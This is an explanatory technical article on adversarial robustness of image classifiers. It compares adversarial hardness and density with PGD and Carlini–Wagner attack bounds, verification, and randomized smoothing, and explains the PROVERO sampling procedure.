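# Adversarial hardness as a measure of neural network robustness, and how well it agrees with gradient-based attacks

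## Adversarial examples and what attacks measure

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a neural network to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and most of it measures robustness with attacks, in which a program searches for a change that causes a wrong answer and the researcher records how small a change was enough. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduced adversarial hardness, a measure that doesn't require this search. It is roughly the largest size up to which random perturbations almost never change the network's answer. The paper reported that adversarial hardness closely tracks the results of two well-known attacks. Judging that claim requires a fairly exact understanding of what an attack measures.

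### Classifiers and their blind spots

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each input is a 28 × 28 grey-scale image, represented by 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and the labels are the ten digits. The network computes a score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the network outputs the label with the highest probability. Each image can be treated as a point in a 784-dimensional space, which the network divides into regions with different labels. The decision boundary is the surface between these regions, where two labels tie for the highest score.

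This boundary runs surprisingly close to ordinary images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They coined the term "adversarial example" for the altered images, and it now covers any input changed within a stated limit so that the network gives a wrong answer.

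Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change has almost no effect on accuracy. On a small MNIST network with two hidden layers, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will rarely hit. Any measure built on random sampling, including hardness, may therefore miss them.

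### How large is a change?

Research on adversarial examples mostly uses two norms to measure the size of a change to an image. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L∞ (L-infinity) norm is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change.

In an image with four pixels, raising every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. Raising only one pixel by 0.2 gives a distance of 0.2 under both norms. The two changes are therefore equally large in L2, but the second is twice as large in L∞. When every pixel shifts by the same amount, the gap between the two distances grows with the number of pixels. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 in L∞ but 2.8 in L2. A perturbation radius ε, the largest change that an evaluation allows, is therefore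 meaningless unless the norm is specified.

For a given norm, each input has a nearest adversarial distance, ε_min, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. Baluta and colleagues describe it as the ground truth that a security analyst wants to know. An attack instead produces an attack bound, the size of the smallest successful perturbation the attack finds, which is always at least ε_min.

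Researchers usually report a coarser measure, the attack success rate at a fixed radius, which is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack succeeds within that radius. They want to know the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) calls this adversarial accuracy and treats it and the average ε_min as two ways of scoring the same thing.

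### From attack bounds to success rates

Suppose a network classifies five inputs correctly and an attack finds L∞ bounds of 0.03 for input A, 0.05 for B, 0.08 for C, 0.12 for D and 0.20 for E. An adversarial example at distance 0.03 also lies within every larger radius, so the success rate at any ε is the share of bounds no greater than ε.

| Radius ε | Inputs that fall | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy is at most |
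|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | none | 0% | 100% |
| 0.05 | A, B | 40% | 60% |
| 0.10 | A, B, C | 60% | 40% |
| 0.15 | A, B, C, D | 80% | 20% |
| 0.20 | all five | 100% | 0% |

Converting the list to a curve discards the information about which input had which bound. A measure that gave the same inputs the values 0.20, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03, in that order, would produce the same curve as the one in the table, even though it would rank the inputs in reverse. A measure that doubled every bound would correlate perfectly with the attack across inputs, but the success rate at ε = 0.05 would drop from 40% to zero.

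Baluta and colleagues paired hardness with perturbation size for each input of a network. They did not compare hardness with attack success rates, so a strong correlation means only that hardness tends to be high where the attack bound is high. Without further calibration, it does not show how often an attack will succeed at a given radius.

The size of the change can also distinguish attacks that have the same success rate. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compared its L2 attack with DeepFool, an earlier method, on 1,000 small colour images from CIFAR-10. Both attacks succeeded on every image when changes of any size counted, but the average change was 0.17 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.85 for DeepFool.

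### Projected gradient descent

Both attacks in the original test of hardness are gradient-based, meaning they use the derivative of a loss with respect to the input to change the image's pixels while the network's weights stay fixed. Training also uses derivatives, but to adjust the weights instead of the pixels.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the reference method. The attacker chooses a radius ε and looks for the point within it where the loss is highest. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so a high loss means that the network has nearly abandoned the right answer. The search starts from a random point within the radius and repeats one update:

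new x = Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x)) )

The gradient ∇L(x) has one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. PGD uses only the signs of these numbers, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the same step α. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and always has a positive gradient goes to 0.54, then 0.58, then 0.62, which the projection reduces to 0.60.

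Because the loss surface has many separate peaks, a single run of PGD may end at a low one, so attackers restart it from several random points and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist attacks of L∞ radius 0.3. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that takes one big step, left it with 95.6% accuracy. PGD with 40 steps and a single start reduced that to 93.2%, and 100 steps with 20 restarts reduced it to 89.3%. These figures are different estimates of the same robust accuracy, since the network did not change.

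Mądry and colleagues nonetheless argued that PGD is close to the strongest attack possible using gradients alone. They ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find significantly higher peaks, but conceded that isolated ones might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), however, notes in its review of earlier work that iterative attacks are more effective when they carry some momentum from one step to the next.

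A single PGD run shows only whether the attack succeeds at one radius, so finding an attack bound requires runs at several radii. Baluta and colleagues ran PGD at 30 values of ε for each input and used the smallest value at which it succeeded as the bound.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner built the search for a small change into the objective itself. The attacker picks a wrong label t and looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

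size of δ + c · f(x + δ)

where f is the highest logit among the other labels minus the logit of t, or zero if that difference is negative. If t scores 2 and the leading label scores 5, then f is 3, and it reaches zero once t has caught up. There is no hard radius and hence no projection onto one. The penalty f pushes the image towards the boundary while the size term pulls it back towards the original.

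The constant c sets the weight of f relative to the size term. When c is tiny, the size term dominates and the image hardly changes. When c is large, the search crosses the boundary by whatever route lowers f fastest and ends up further from the original image than necessary. In their main comparison of design choices, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds, with 10,000 gradient steps at each value. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and let the optimiser adjust w. They also restart the search from new points no further from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far.

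Penalising the L∞ norm directly makes the search oscillate between pixels, because the norm depends only on the largest change. The L∞ version of the attack therefore penalises every pixel change above a ceiling, and lowers the ceiling by 10% each time all the changes stay below it.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f, and the average distortion was three times as large with the worst as with the best. Cross-entropy, the loss that earlier work had mostly used, was the worst. An attack bound evidently depends on the design of the attack as well as on the network.

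### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the gap between them

If an attack finds an altered image at distance 0.08 that the network misclassifies, then ε_min is at most 0.08, regardless of how the algorithm found the image. A failed attack does not rule out such an image, because the search may have reached the wrong local optimum. Attacks therefore give only upper bounds on ε_min, and their success rates likewise give upper bounds on robust accuracy.

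Weak attacks can make a network look much more robust than it is. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden networks, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded every time. They found that distillation had made the logits about a hundred times larger, which pushed the softmax probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero. The earlier attacks failed because they relied on that gradient. Distillation had moved the decision boundary rather little, with the average L2 bound on MNIST rising from 1.36 to 1.7.

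Researchers call this gradient masking, and distillation was not the only case. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) re-examined several published defences with stronger attacks, including some that need no gradients. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to below 10% for a CIFAR-10 defence, and from 75% to zero for a defence on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They describe such defences as robust through "obscurity", meaning that many adversarial examples exist but the chosen attack fails to find them.

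Formal verification can give a lower bound on ε_min. A verifier tries to prove that no point within a given radius receives a different label, and if it succeeds, ε_min must be larger than that radius. Tjeng and colleagues do this by translating the network into linear constraints with on/off variables and passing them to a solver. For one MNIST network at L∞ radius 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of test images and proved that none existed for the others, which gives an exact robust accuracy of 95.62%.

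Repeating such proofs at different radii narrows the range that contains ε_min. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) started with a range from zero to the distance found by a Carlini–Wagner attack, then used a verifier to test radii in between until the two ends were within 0.001 of each other. The MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons, and only 38 of the 90 L∞ searches on its ordinarily trained version finished. On those 38, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the proven minimum averaged 0.038, so the attack came close to the minimum on average.

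However, the gap varied widely around this average. In many instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% below what the attack had found, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction, and random restarts did not help much. When the attack did badly on an image for one target label, it also often did badly for many of the others. A proportionally constant gap would preserve correlations with ε_min, but this variation weakens them, so the attack bound is a noisy stand-in for ε_min when comparing inputs, even on a tiny network with a strong attack.

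Verification would establish how robust a network is if it scaled. Tjeng and colleagues handled networks with over 100,000 units, far more than earlier exact methods could, but the five ImageNet networks that Baluta and colleagues wanted to assess have between 15 and 50 million. ERAN, the verifier they regarded as the most scalable, timed out on all five. For networks of that size, analysts have only attack bounds, which change whenever someone invents a better attack, so Baluta and colleagues call attack-based evaluation "a moving target". They wanted to know whether robustness can be measured without depending on the best attack currently available.

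## Adversarial density and adversarial hardness defined

Baluta and colleagues counted adversarial examples instead of searching for the nearest one. They started with an image that a network classifies correctly and added random changes up to some fixed size. The adversarial density is the fraction of the altered images that get a different label, and they derived hardness from it.

### From density to hardness

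For a network f, a correctly classified input x and a perturbation radius ε,

density(x, ε) = Pr[ f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) ]

where δ is a random draw from all perturbations of size at most ε, each equally likely. If 3 of 1,000 random perturbations change the label, the estimated density is 0.003. Some researchers use the complement, the probability that the label survives, which appears as probabilistic robustness in the list of metrics in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024). *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) approaches the same question with a different measure, adversarial sparsity.

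An attack on x at a given radius either succeeds or fails, but density can take any value from 0 to 1. Density is zero at every radius below ε_min. Above ε_min, adversarial examples exist, but they may be so rare that no practical amount of random sampling would find one.

To get from density to hardness, the analyst chooses a density threshold θ that counts as negligible and looks for the largest radius up to which the density stays within it:

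ε_Hard(x) = the largest ε such that density(x, ε′) ≤ θ for every ε′ ≤ ε

Baluta and colleagues used θ = 0.001 in their comparison with attacks, so they treated one adversarial perturbation in a thousand as negligible. Their tool PROVERO tests each radius by random sampling and returns "Yes" or "No". At the settings they used, a "Yes" rules out a density above 0.002 with 99% confidence, but a density between 0.001 and 0.002 can still produce a "Yes".

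Suppose two inputs, P and Q, have the following densities, and the analyst tests only these five radii.

| Radius ε | Density around P | Density around Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 0.10 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

With θ = 0.001, P has a hardness of 0.10 and Q has 0.05, so P looks more robust. With θ = 0.01, P has 0.15 and Q has 0.20, so the order reverses, though neither ranking is wrong. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* criticises the minimum perturbation for not reflecting robustness across the full range of perturbation sizes. The same criticism applies to hardness, because it reduces a whole curve to one point.

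Since there are no adversarial examples below ε_min, the exact hardness of an input cannot be smaller than its ε_min, but it can be much larger. Baluta and colleagues tested PixelDP, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and computes a radius within which it guarantees that no adversarial example exists. On 25 CIFAR-10 images, with θ raised to 0.01, they found a hardness five times the guaranteed radius. The two results are compatible because the guarantee rules out every adversarial example within the smaller radius, while the hardness value allows roughly one perturbation in a hundred to be adversarial within the larger one.

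The idea is older than PROVERO. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, defined robustness to random noise as the largest radius at which a random perturbation changes the label with at most a chosen small probability. They worked with two-label classifiers and the L2 norm, and drew perturbations of exactly the given size instead of up to that size. They also noted that this radius is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Baluta and colleagues added a sampling procedure with a statistical guarantee, which they ran on large networks with many labels, and a comparison with attacks.

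### What the number depends on

Hardness is a radius, so its value depends on the norm. A random L∞ perturbation of radius 0.1 on an MNIST image has an L2 length of about 1.6, sixteen times the maximum that an L2 radius of 0.1 would allow. Baluta and colleagues therefore used L∞ when comparing hardness with PGD and L2 when comparing it with the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Adversarial density also depends on the sampling distribution. They sampled uniformly from the ball of radius ε around the input, which contains all points within that distance. In many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. In 784 dimensions, only 0.99 to the power of 784, or about 0.0004, of the volume lies within 99% of the radius. Nearly every sampled L2 perturbation therefore has almost the full permitted size, and it makes little difference whether one samples from the ball or from its surface,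 as Fawzi and colleagues did. A distribution that favoured smaller changes, or changes that resemble blur or a shift in lighting, could give quite different densities for the same network and the same ε.

There is also the question of what to do with impossible pixel values. Most of an MNIST image is black background, where pixels are already at zero, and half of all uniform changes would push them below it. The analyst could:

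- feed the network the invalid values unchanged;
- clip them to zero, so that half of the draws leave a black pixel as it was;
- draw only from valid values, so that every draw brightens the pixel.

At an L∞ radius of 0.2, clipping out-of-range values brightens a black pixel by 0.05 on average, while sampling only valid values brightens it by 0.1. This difference adds up across 600 background pixels, and the network may well respond differently. Baluta and colleagues specify uniform sampling but do not mention clipping. Anyone reproducing their numbers has to choose between the two methods, particularly since the Carlini–Wagner attack searches only among valid images.

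### Density, hardness and adversarial frequency

"The probability that an input is adversarially perturbable" could easily describe density, but it could also describe the share of inputs that have at least one adversarial example nearby. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, named this share the adversarial frequency:

frequency(ε) = Pr[ ε_min(x) ≤ ε ], with x a random input

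Adversarial density is an average over perturbations of a single input. Adversarial frequency is the proportion of inputs for which an adversarial example exists. Hardness is measured in the units of the norm, so it isn't a probability.

Adversarial frequency and average density can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose every input to one network has adversarial examples within 0.1, but they make up only one in a billion of the perturbations within that distance. The network's adversarial frequency is 100%, and its average density is 0.000000001. A second network has no adversarial examples within 0.1 for 99% of inputs, but half of all perturbations change the label of the remaining 1%. Its frequency is 1%, but its average density is 0.005, five million times that of the first network. The second network is the better choice against an attacker, but the first is better if the concern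 is random sensor noise.

Bastani and colleagues paired frequency with adversarial severity, the average ε_min among the inputs that have an adversarial example within ε. If the five attack bounds in Section 1's example equaled ε_min, the frequency at ε = 0.10 would be 60%, and the severity would be the average of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08, or about 0.053. Despite the name, a lower severity is worse, because the adversarial examples are closer to the original inputs. Bastani and colleagues considered frequency more important and used severity to separate networks with similar frequencies.

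Bastani and colleagues made the same complaint about attacks four years before Baluta and colleagues did. Researchers would harden a network against the adversarial examples found by one algorithm and then test it with that same algorithm. When Bastani and colleagues did this to an MNIST network with the search method of Szegedy and colleagues, the network appeared more robust. The improvement disappeared when they tested it with their own, more accurate method.

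Frequency has the same problem, though, because it requires ε_min for every input. Bastani and colleagues had to approximate ε_min by searching only the region around each input where the network behaves as a linear function. This search can overestimate ε_min, which makes the frequency look too low. Density's main practical advantage is that it can be estimated without knowing ε_min.

### From inputs to networks

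Baluta and colleagues define hardness for one network and one input. Scoring the whole network requires combining the values for many inputs, and the obvious way is to average them. Fawzi and colleagues averaged their version, and contrasted such averages with the margin of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. That margin is the smallest distance from any training point to the boundary.

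An average hardness can hide the inputs that an attacker would choose. Suppose network A has a hardness of 0.10 on each of ten inputs, while network B has 0.13 on eight of them and 0.02 on the other two. B has the higher average, 0.108, although its two weakest inputs are only a fifth as hard as any in A. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, proposed scoring a network by the minimum of their own measure over inputs, and left open whether an average would be better. A minimum would rank A above B, but one mislabelled or ambiguous test image could determine the whole score. Reporting the distribution of hardness over inputs avoids both problems.

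The average also depends on which inputs it includes. Hardness makes sense only for inputs the network classifies correctly, so an analyst has to leave out the misclassified ones or give them a value of zero. Fawzi and colleagues point out that a classifier which gives every input the same label is perfectly robust. A network that called every image a 3 would have unlimited hardness on every actual 3, and if the analyst left out the other digits, its average hardness would be higher than that of any useful classifier. The analyst therefore needs to report accuracy alongside hardness.

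### When density falls as the radius grows

Unlike an attack's success rate, density can fall as the radius grows, because it is a ratio and enlarging the ball adds correctly classified points as well as adversarial ones.

An input might, for example, be surrounded by a thin adversarial shell, where the network is right at every distance up to 0.100, wrong between 0.100 and 0.101, and right again beyond that. The density is easy to calculate because the volume of a ball in n dimensions grows with the nth power of its radius.

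| Radius ε | Density in 2 dimensions | Density in 784 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.101 | 1.97% | 99.96% |
| 0.102 | 1.93% | 0.04% |
| 0.200 | 0.50% | practically 0% |
| 0.500 | 0.08% | practically 0% |

In 784 dimensions, the density rises from zero to nearly one and falls back below θ = 0.001 while the radius grows by only 2%. If hardness is defined as the largest radius up to which the density stays negligible, the hardness of this input is 0.100. If it is defined as the largest radius at which the density is negligible, it could be 0.5 or more, even though the shell lies within that radius.

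Baluta and colleagues' wording fits both readings. They call hardness the highest perturbation bound for which the density is below θ, which suggests the larger value, but they also describe it as a bound below which PROVERO returns "Yes" and above which it does not. The second description assumes a single cut-off, but the shell example has two, so the result depends on the search. A program that starts at a small radius and moves outwards in fine steps would stop at 0.100, while one that tests only 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on would miss the shell. The definition given above uses the first crossing, which is the cautious reading.

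A complete shell is artificial, but a milder version could occur in a real classifier. If a network labels heavy noise as an 8, it might misclassify an image of an 8 at moderate noise and label it "correctly" again once the noise hides the digit. The density around this image would rise and then fall as the radius grows. An analyst can check for this by testing radii well beyond the first "No" and plotting density against radius.

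### When a close adversarial example leaves no trace

Hardness can also miss an adversarial example very close to the input. Suppose the network mislabels every point in a small cube centred at an L∞ distance of 0.02 from an MNIST image and extending 0.005 from its centre along each pixel axis. The nearest adversarial example is then at a distance of 0.015. At ε = 0.1, however, the cube makes up only (0.005/0.1)^784 of the permitted perturbations, or about 1 in 10^1020.

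Even large regions can go undetected in this way. A cube with sides nine-tenths as long as those of the permitted region would contain only about 1 in 10^36 of the perturbations. If the rest of the boundary is far away, the hardness of this input might be 0.2 or 0.3, even though its ε_min is 0.015. A "Yes" from PROVERO at a radius of 0.2 or 0.3 would be correct, because the density is below one in a thousand.

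This is the "pocket" that Szegedy and colleagues had in mind. If the adversarial examples of real networks were all in isolated pockets like this, we would have no reason to expect hardness to follow ε_min. Whether it does depends on the shape of the boundary, particularly on whether the nearest adversarial example belongs to a large region that random perturbations also reach.

### Two classifiers and a majority vote

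Baluta and colleagues illustrate the difference between density and distance with a drawing of two classifiers around the same input x. In the first, f₁, the boundary is farther from x, but a large region with the wrong label takes up most of the ball of radius ε. In the second, f₂, a small part of the wrong region is closer to x, but most of the ball has the right label. The first classifier therefore has the larger ε_min but also the higher adversarial density.

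Which one is better depends on how it will be used. In randomized smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples, the network classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If f₁ mislabels 60% of the perturbations around x and f₂ mislabels 1%, then out of 1,000 noisy copies, f₁ would classify about 400 correctly and f₂ about 990. The majority vote would therefore be wrong for f₁ and right for f₂, even though f₂ has an adversarial example closer to x.

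The vote also comes with a guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, proved that if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer within an L2 radius of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the probability of the most common label, p_B is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With two labels this simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.06 if 60% of the noisy copies agree, 0.58 if 99% agree and 0.77 if 99.9% agree. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone.

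In practice, p_A has to be estimated. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which takes 100,000 noisy copies, computes a cautious lower estimate of p_A, and abstains if that estimate is not above one half. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) follows this procedure closely but uses a different formula for the radius.

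A low density of errors under Gaussian noise therefore guarantees a distance, but only for the smoothed classifier. The original network may still have an adversarial example right next to x. The guarantee also covers only the stability of the prediction, not its correctness. In the example above, if the same 60% held under Gaussian noise, the procedure would give f₁'s wrong answer a radius of 0.06.

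Density is clearly the more relevant quantity for choosing a network to smooth, and the relevance of hardness is less clear. With two labels, the vote changes when the density passes one half, while hardness at θ = 0.001 describes a much earlier point on the curve. Inputs P and Q showed that a ranking at one threshold need not hold at another. An analyst would do better to measure the base network's error rate under the noise that the defence will use.

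### The attacker needs only one weak point

One objection to density is that attackers don't choose perturbations at random. If one perturbation in a billion works and the attacker can find it, the other 999,999,999 offer no protection, so on this view only ε_min matters. Baluta and colleagues raise this objection themselves and caution that hardness is technically different from ε_min.

Part of their reply is the smoothing example, a security application where density matters more than ε_min. The example is correct, but it concerns the smoothed classifier rather than the original network. An attacker will look for the smoothed classifier's weakest point, so the defender still wants to know the distance to it. Density helps because it gives a lower bound on that distance. This doesn't show that density is a good measure of security for networks without smoothing, which are the great majority.

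Baluta and colleagues also argue that density is more practical to measure. Neither attacks nor verifiers can determine ε_min for large networks, whereas estimating density requires only running the network on chosen inputs, without access to its internals. But this justifies using density as a proxy for ε_min only if density tracks ε_min, and the pocket example shows that it does not always do so.

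They make a different case for density outside security, arguing that for many applications it is enough to know that the chance of failure is small. They cite proposals for self-driving cars that would set maximum failure rates for the systems that perceive the road. This argument works well for accidental failures, provided that the random perturbations resemble the disturbances a car would meet, but it doesn't apply when someone is trying to cause a failure.

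Some attackers rely on chance. *PROVEN* (2018), which also takes a probabilistic approach to certifying robustness, cites an experiment in which random Gaussian noise fooled Google's Cloud Vision service. Hardness directly measures the difficulty of this kind of attack, but θ = 0.001 is a lenient standard for it. At a density of exactly 0.001, an attacker who tries random perturbations needs 1,000 attempts on average and has a 63% chance of succeeding within the first 1,000. A service that answers thousands of queries from the same user would offer little protection at that density.

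The remaining reply, and the most important one, is empirical. If hardness is high where the best attacks need large perturbations and low where they need small ones, it is a useful stand-in for attack results, whatever the theoretical differences. The strength of the objection then depends on how often real networks resemble the pocket example, and on whether an attacker would pick the inputs where the two measures disagree.

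### Other meanings of "hardness"

Papernot and colleagues used the word in 2015 for something that depends entirely on an attack. Their hardness belongs to a pair of labels, a source s and a target t, and describes how much an attack must alter images of s to make a network call them t. They ran their attack with nine different limits on the share of pixels it could change, from 0.3% to 38.3%. For each limit they recorded the success rate τ and the average distortion, and they defined hardness as the area under the resulting curve:

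H(s, t) = ∫ distortion(s, t, τ) dτ

If the success rate rises from 20% to 80% while the average distortion grows from 2% to 4% of the pixels, that part of the curve contributes 0.6 × 3%, or 1.8 percentage points. A pair has a high value when the attack needs large changes to succeed. On MNIST, images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to. It was also hard to turn other digits into a 1 or a 7. A better attack would lower these values but would not change the adversarial hardness defined by Baluta and colleagues.

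In theoretical computer science, a problem is hard if no efficient algorithm can solve it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, constructed a classification task for which a robust classifier exists and relatively few training examples contain enough information to find it. However, no efficient algorithm in the broad class of statistical query algorithms can learn a robust classifier for this task, though a non-robust one is easy to learn. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, strengthened the result by basing it on a standard cryptographic assumption. Hardness in this sense describes the difficulty of training a robust classifier for a task, so it does not score a particular network or image.

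Adversarial examples can also exist but be too hard for an attacker to find, which bears on the weakest-point objection. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, attached a digital signature to every input, a short code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. Their classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match. Nearby adversarial examples exist, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could alter an input slightly and forge a new signature by trying every possibility, but a realistic attacker cannot find them without breaking the cryptography.

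ε_min would rate this classifier as fragile, although in practice it is secure. Random sampling would find almost no adversarial examples either, but that is much weaker evidence of security, because a low density rules out only an attacker who guesses. A gradient-based attack can find in a few dozen steps what random sampling would never find. Garg and colleagues left open whether image classifiers can gain any real protection from computational hardness.

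## Estimating hardness by random sampling

To estimate adversarial density, the analyst applies random perturbations to an image and counts the hits, which are the perturbations that change the network's label. A low count may be due to chance, so the analyst also needs a rule that converts the count into a claim about density with a known confidence level.

### A run without hits

The simplest rule accepts an image only if a fixed number of random perturbations produce no hits. If the density is 0.001, each perturbation leaves the label unchanged with probability 0.999, and all n do so with probability 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 1% at n = 4,603. An analyst who draws 4,603 perturbations without a hit can therefore say with 99% confidence that the density is below 0.001.

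The sample size of 4,603 depends only on the threshold and the confidence level, so it is the same for a small MNIST network and for one with 50 million units. The 99% confidence level means that the procedure passes an image with a density of 0.001 or more in at most 1% of runs.

However, the rule also rejects many images that it should accept. An image with a density of 0.0005, half the threshold, has only a 10% chance of producing no hits in 4,603 perturbations. Even at a density of 0.0001, the chance is 63%. A search for the largest acceptable radius would often stop too early, so a better rule has to allow some hits.

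### Estimating density directly

The obvious alternative is to estimate the density closely enough to compare it with the threshold θ. Baluta and colleagues take this as their baseline. The analyst chooses an error tolerance η and an allowed failure probability δ, draws

N > 12 · ln(1/δ) / η²

perturbations, and accepts the image if the observed share of hits is at most θ + η/2. The formula comes from a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far an observed share is likely to stray from the true probability. For η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 it gives 12 × 4.605 / 0.000001, or over 55 million perturbations for one image at one radius. Baluta and colleagues estimate that this would take more than 8 days on their GPUs for a 152-layer network.

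The required number of samples is so large partly because the bound has a loose constant. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard bound, gives the same guarantee with about 9.2 million samples. The bigger reason is that both bounds must hold for every possible density, including values near one half, where the number of hits varies most. With 100,000 samples, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.0016 if the true density is 0.5, but only 0.0001 if it is 0.001. Telling a density of 0.001 from 0.002 therefore takes far fewer samples than either bound requires.

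Knowing θ also lets the analyst stop sampling early. If θ is 0.001 and a third of the first hundred perturbations are hits, the analyst can conclude that the density exceeds θ without estimating it more precisely.

### PROVERO's guarantee

PROVERO uses both savings. The user supplies θ, η and δ, and the tool promises that:

- if the density is at most θ, it returns "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ;
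- if the density is above θ + η, it returns "No" with probability at least 1 − δ.

It gives no guarantee for densities between θ and θ + η. The user can make this gap as narrow as they like, but a narrower gap takes more samples, and no finite number can close it.

The guarantee requires independent samples but no assumptions about the network's architecture or training. PROVERO can in principle check any property that holds or fails for each input, and the paper mentions fairness and privacy as examples. According to the tool's README (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2021), the code handles only robustness so far, but users can add other properties by writing a sampling method for them.

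### The TESTER routine

PROVERO repeatedly calls a routine called TESTER, which takes two densities, θ₁ < θ₂, and decides whether the true density is at most θ₁ or above θ₂. TESTER draws N perturbations and returns "Yes" if the share of hits is at most a cut-off t between θ₁ and θ₂, and "No" otherwise.

The sample size follows from two Chernoff bounds. For a true density μ, an observed share p̂ and a deviation d, Baluta and colleagues use

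Pr[ p̂ ≥ μ + d ] ≤ exp(−N·d² / 3μ)

Pr[ p̂ ≤ μ − d ] ≤ exp(−N·d² / 2μ)

The first bound limits the chance of a wrong "No" when the density is θ₁, and the second limits the chance of a wrong "Yes" when it is θ₂. Setting both equal to δ gives the distance that the cut-off must keep from each end: √(3θ₁ · ln(1/δ) / N) above θ₁ and √(2θ₂ · ln(1/δ) / N) below θ₂. These distances shrink as N grows. The smallest sufficient N is the one at which they exactly fill the gap between θ₁ and θ₂:

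N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ)

To separate 0.001 from 0.002 with δ = 0.01, TESTER needs 64,142 samples and sets the cut-off at 0.00146. The baseline needs 55 million samples, over 800 times as many, and the difference comes entirely from using θ in the formula. Wider gaps need far fewer samples, with only 11 needed to separate 0.002 from 1.

### Proving and refuting intervals

PROVERO tests wide intervals first because they need fewer samples. A proving interval lies below the threshold and ends at θ. The first one runs from 0 to θ, and a "Yes" there shows that the density is below θ, so PROVERO stops and returns "Yes". A refuting interval lies above the threshold and starts at θ + η. The first one runs from θ + η to 1, and if the answer there is "No", PROVERO stops and returns "No". A "No" on a proving interval or a "Yes" on a refuting interval is inconclusive.

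The tool alternates between the two sides of the threshold θ and halves the intervals each time, so each new test is closer to the threshold and takes more computation. It skips intervals no wider than η. Once the intervals on both sides are that narrow, it calls TESTER a final time on the gap from θ to θ + η and returns the result.

Every test is another chance to go wrong. The union bound says that the probability of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the individual error probabilities, so PROVERO divides δ by an upper limit n on the number of tests:

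n = 3 + max(0, log(θ/η)) + max(0, log((1 − θ − η)/η))

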